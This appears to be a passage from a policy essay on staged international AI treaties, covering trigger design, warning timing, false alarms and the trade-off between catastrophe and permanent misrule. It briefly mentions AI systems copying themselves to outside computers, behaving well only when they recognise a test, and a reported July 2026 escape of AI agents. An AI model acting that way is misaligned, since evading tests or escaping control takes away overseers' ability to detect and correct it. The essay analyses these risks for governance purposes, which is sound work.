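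A staged agreement is also attractive because governments can sign it for opposite reasons. A worried government expects the trigger to be met and wants the limits in place when it is, while a sceptical one expects that it never will be and so sees little to lose by signing. Lempert and colleagues describe something similar in disputes over construction projects, where both sides may accept an environmental assessment if they believe the decision depends on it.

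Under such a bargain, the sceptical government has a strong incentive to dispute the evidence when it arrives. The treaty therefore has to specify what evidence counts, who carries out the test and what happens next. The trigger must be more precise than "signs of serious danger". It could be an AI that can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, or one that can do the work of an AI research team without help.

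The chance that the limits apply also depends on the default. Suppose the United States and China each have a 70% chance of accepting that the trigger has been met, and they decide independently. The limits then have a 49% chance of applying if both governments must agree, but a 91% chance if they apply unless both object. Governments may refuse to sign up to the second rule, though, because neither could block the limits alone. As a compromise, the limits could start automatically but expire after 90 days unless both agreed to keep them, much like emergency changes to the cap under the MIRI agreement.

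Adaptive policies can fail in other ways. Lempert and colleagues warn that leaders sometimes pretend to be flexible to put off a hard choice or leave it to their successors. Promising to act on future evidence is an easy way to do this. Flexibility can also weaken a threat. If a country knows that its rivals may relax a limit when the burden of keeping it grows, the country can deliberately add to that burden.

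Governments can limit the harm from a mistake by starting with steps that are easy to undo, such as registering chips or pausing a training run. But a step that is formally reversible may still be hard to undo in practice. Inspectors acquire budgets and allies that make inspections harder to end, and a company that loses its best researchers during a pause may never get them back.

### Would the warning come in time?

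Suppose a warning sign appears two years before AI would become too dangerous to contain at the old pace of progress. Governments need six months to agree on what the sign means and another year to train inspectors and register chips, so they finish with six months to spare. If progress is twice as fast, as METR estimates for well-specified tasks at Anthropic, they have only one year and finish six months too late. If they had trained the inspectors and registered the chips beforehand, they would need only the six months to reach agreement and would finish in time in both cases. A staged agreement can therefore wait to use its powers, but it should make these preparations in advance.

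Some warnings may never come, because an AI could behave well when it recognises that it is being tested, or a company could keep its most alarming results secret. An accident might also be ambiguous, like the first half of the Robot Insurgency exercise. The mild official response to the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents suggests that even a clear warning may not prompt strong action, although no treaty then obliged governments to do more.

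A more sensitive trigger would miss fewer dangers but cause more false alarms. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage trust in the system and create pressure to weaken it, while missed dangers let harm grow unnoticed. How sensitive the trigger should be depends on what happens when it goes off.

Suppose AI is hard to control in 20% of futures. A sensitive trigger goes off in time in 80% of these futures, but also in 10% of the futures in which control is easy. For a cautious trigger, the figures are 60% and 2%. In the example with cooperating states, a missed danger lowers the staged agreement's score by 55 points, from 75 to 20. A false alarm that brings in the full strict authority lowers it by 35 points, from 75 to 40. If the false alarm instead brought in a milder, reversible first step, the score might fall by only 10 points.

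| Trigger | Chance of a missed danger | Chance of a false alarm | Average loss if the response is drastic | Average loss if the response is mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 4% | 8% | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Cautious | 8% | 1.6% | 5.0 points | 4.6 points |

The two triggers are about equally good when the response is drastic, but the sensitive one is clearly better when the response is mild. That advantage assumes that the mild response stops the danger just as well, which is doubtful if a system has already escaped. An agreement could therefore use a sensitive trigger to pause a suspicious training run for a few weeks, and require stronger evidence for a worldwide limit. The pause would give testers time to find that evidence.

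Someone has to maintain the warning system through years when nothing happens. Mengesha expects indicators without steady funding to decay into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Companies could also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, so the testers would need some freedom to change their tests without asking every member.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible power

An adaptive policy cannot correct irreversible mistakes, and both waiting for evidence and acting early can lead to them. The first clear evidence may be a disaster that nobody can undo, while an authority set up early may become impossible to remove.

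How to weigh them depends partly on the numbers. Let *h* be the amount by which an authority reduces the risk of irreversible catastrophe, *m* the risk of permanent misrule that it adds, and *w* how bad permanent misrule is compared with the catastrophe. Leaving other costs and benefits aside, the authority is worth having if

*h* > *w* × *m*.

Suppose an arrangement cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 4% but adds a 3% risk of permanent misrule. It is worth having unless misrule is more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. If it instead adds an 8% risk, it is worth having only if misrule is less than three quarters as bad.

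One reason to give more weight to the catastrophe is that people living under a tyranny may still get rid of it. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 63% chance of collapsing within a century, while nobody recovers from extinction. But this argument is weaker if Finnveden and his co-authors are right that AI could remove the usual causes of collapse. A regime that kept billions of people in misery for millions of years might well be worse than extinction. Many catastrophes would also leave survivors who could rebuild, and permanent misrule would be harder to reverse than those.

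Lempert and colleagues score each policy by several sets of values and look for one that does well by all of them, without settling such disagreements in advance. In the example, someone who especially fears misrule might subtract 20 points from the strict authority's score and 5 from the staged agreement's in every future. If its trigger works, the staged agreement still has the smallest maximum regret, at 15. If the trigger is late, resilience replaces the strict authority as the policy with the smallest maximum regret, at 40, compared with 55 for the staged agreement and 75 for the strict authority. People with different fears can therefore support the same staged agreement if they trust its trigger, but would choose different policies if they did not.

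A policy that does well on average can still carry an unacceptable risk. Governments could first set a maximum acceptable risk for each of the two kinds of irreversible loss, reject every policy that exceeds either limit, and compare the rest by regret. They would have to estimate those risks without good data, and might disagree about the limits as much as they now do about the policies. If no policy met both limits, they would have to design a new one or state which risk they would accept above its limit.
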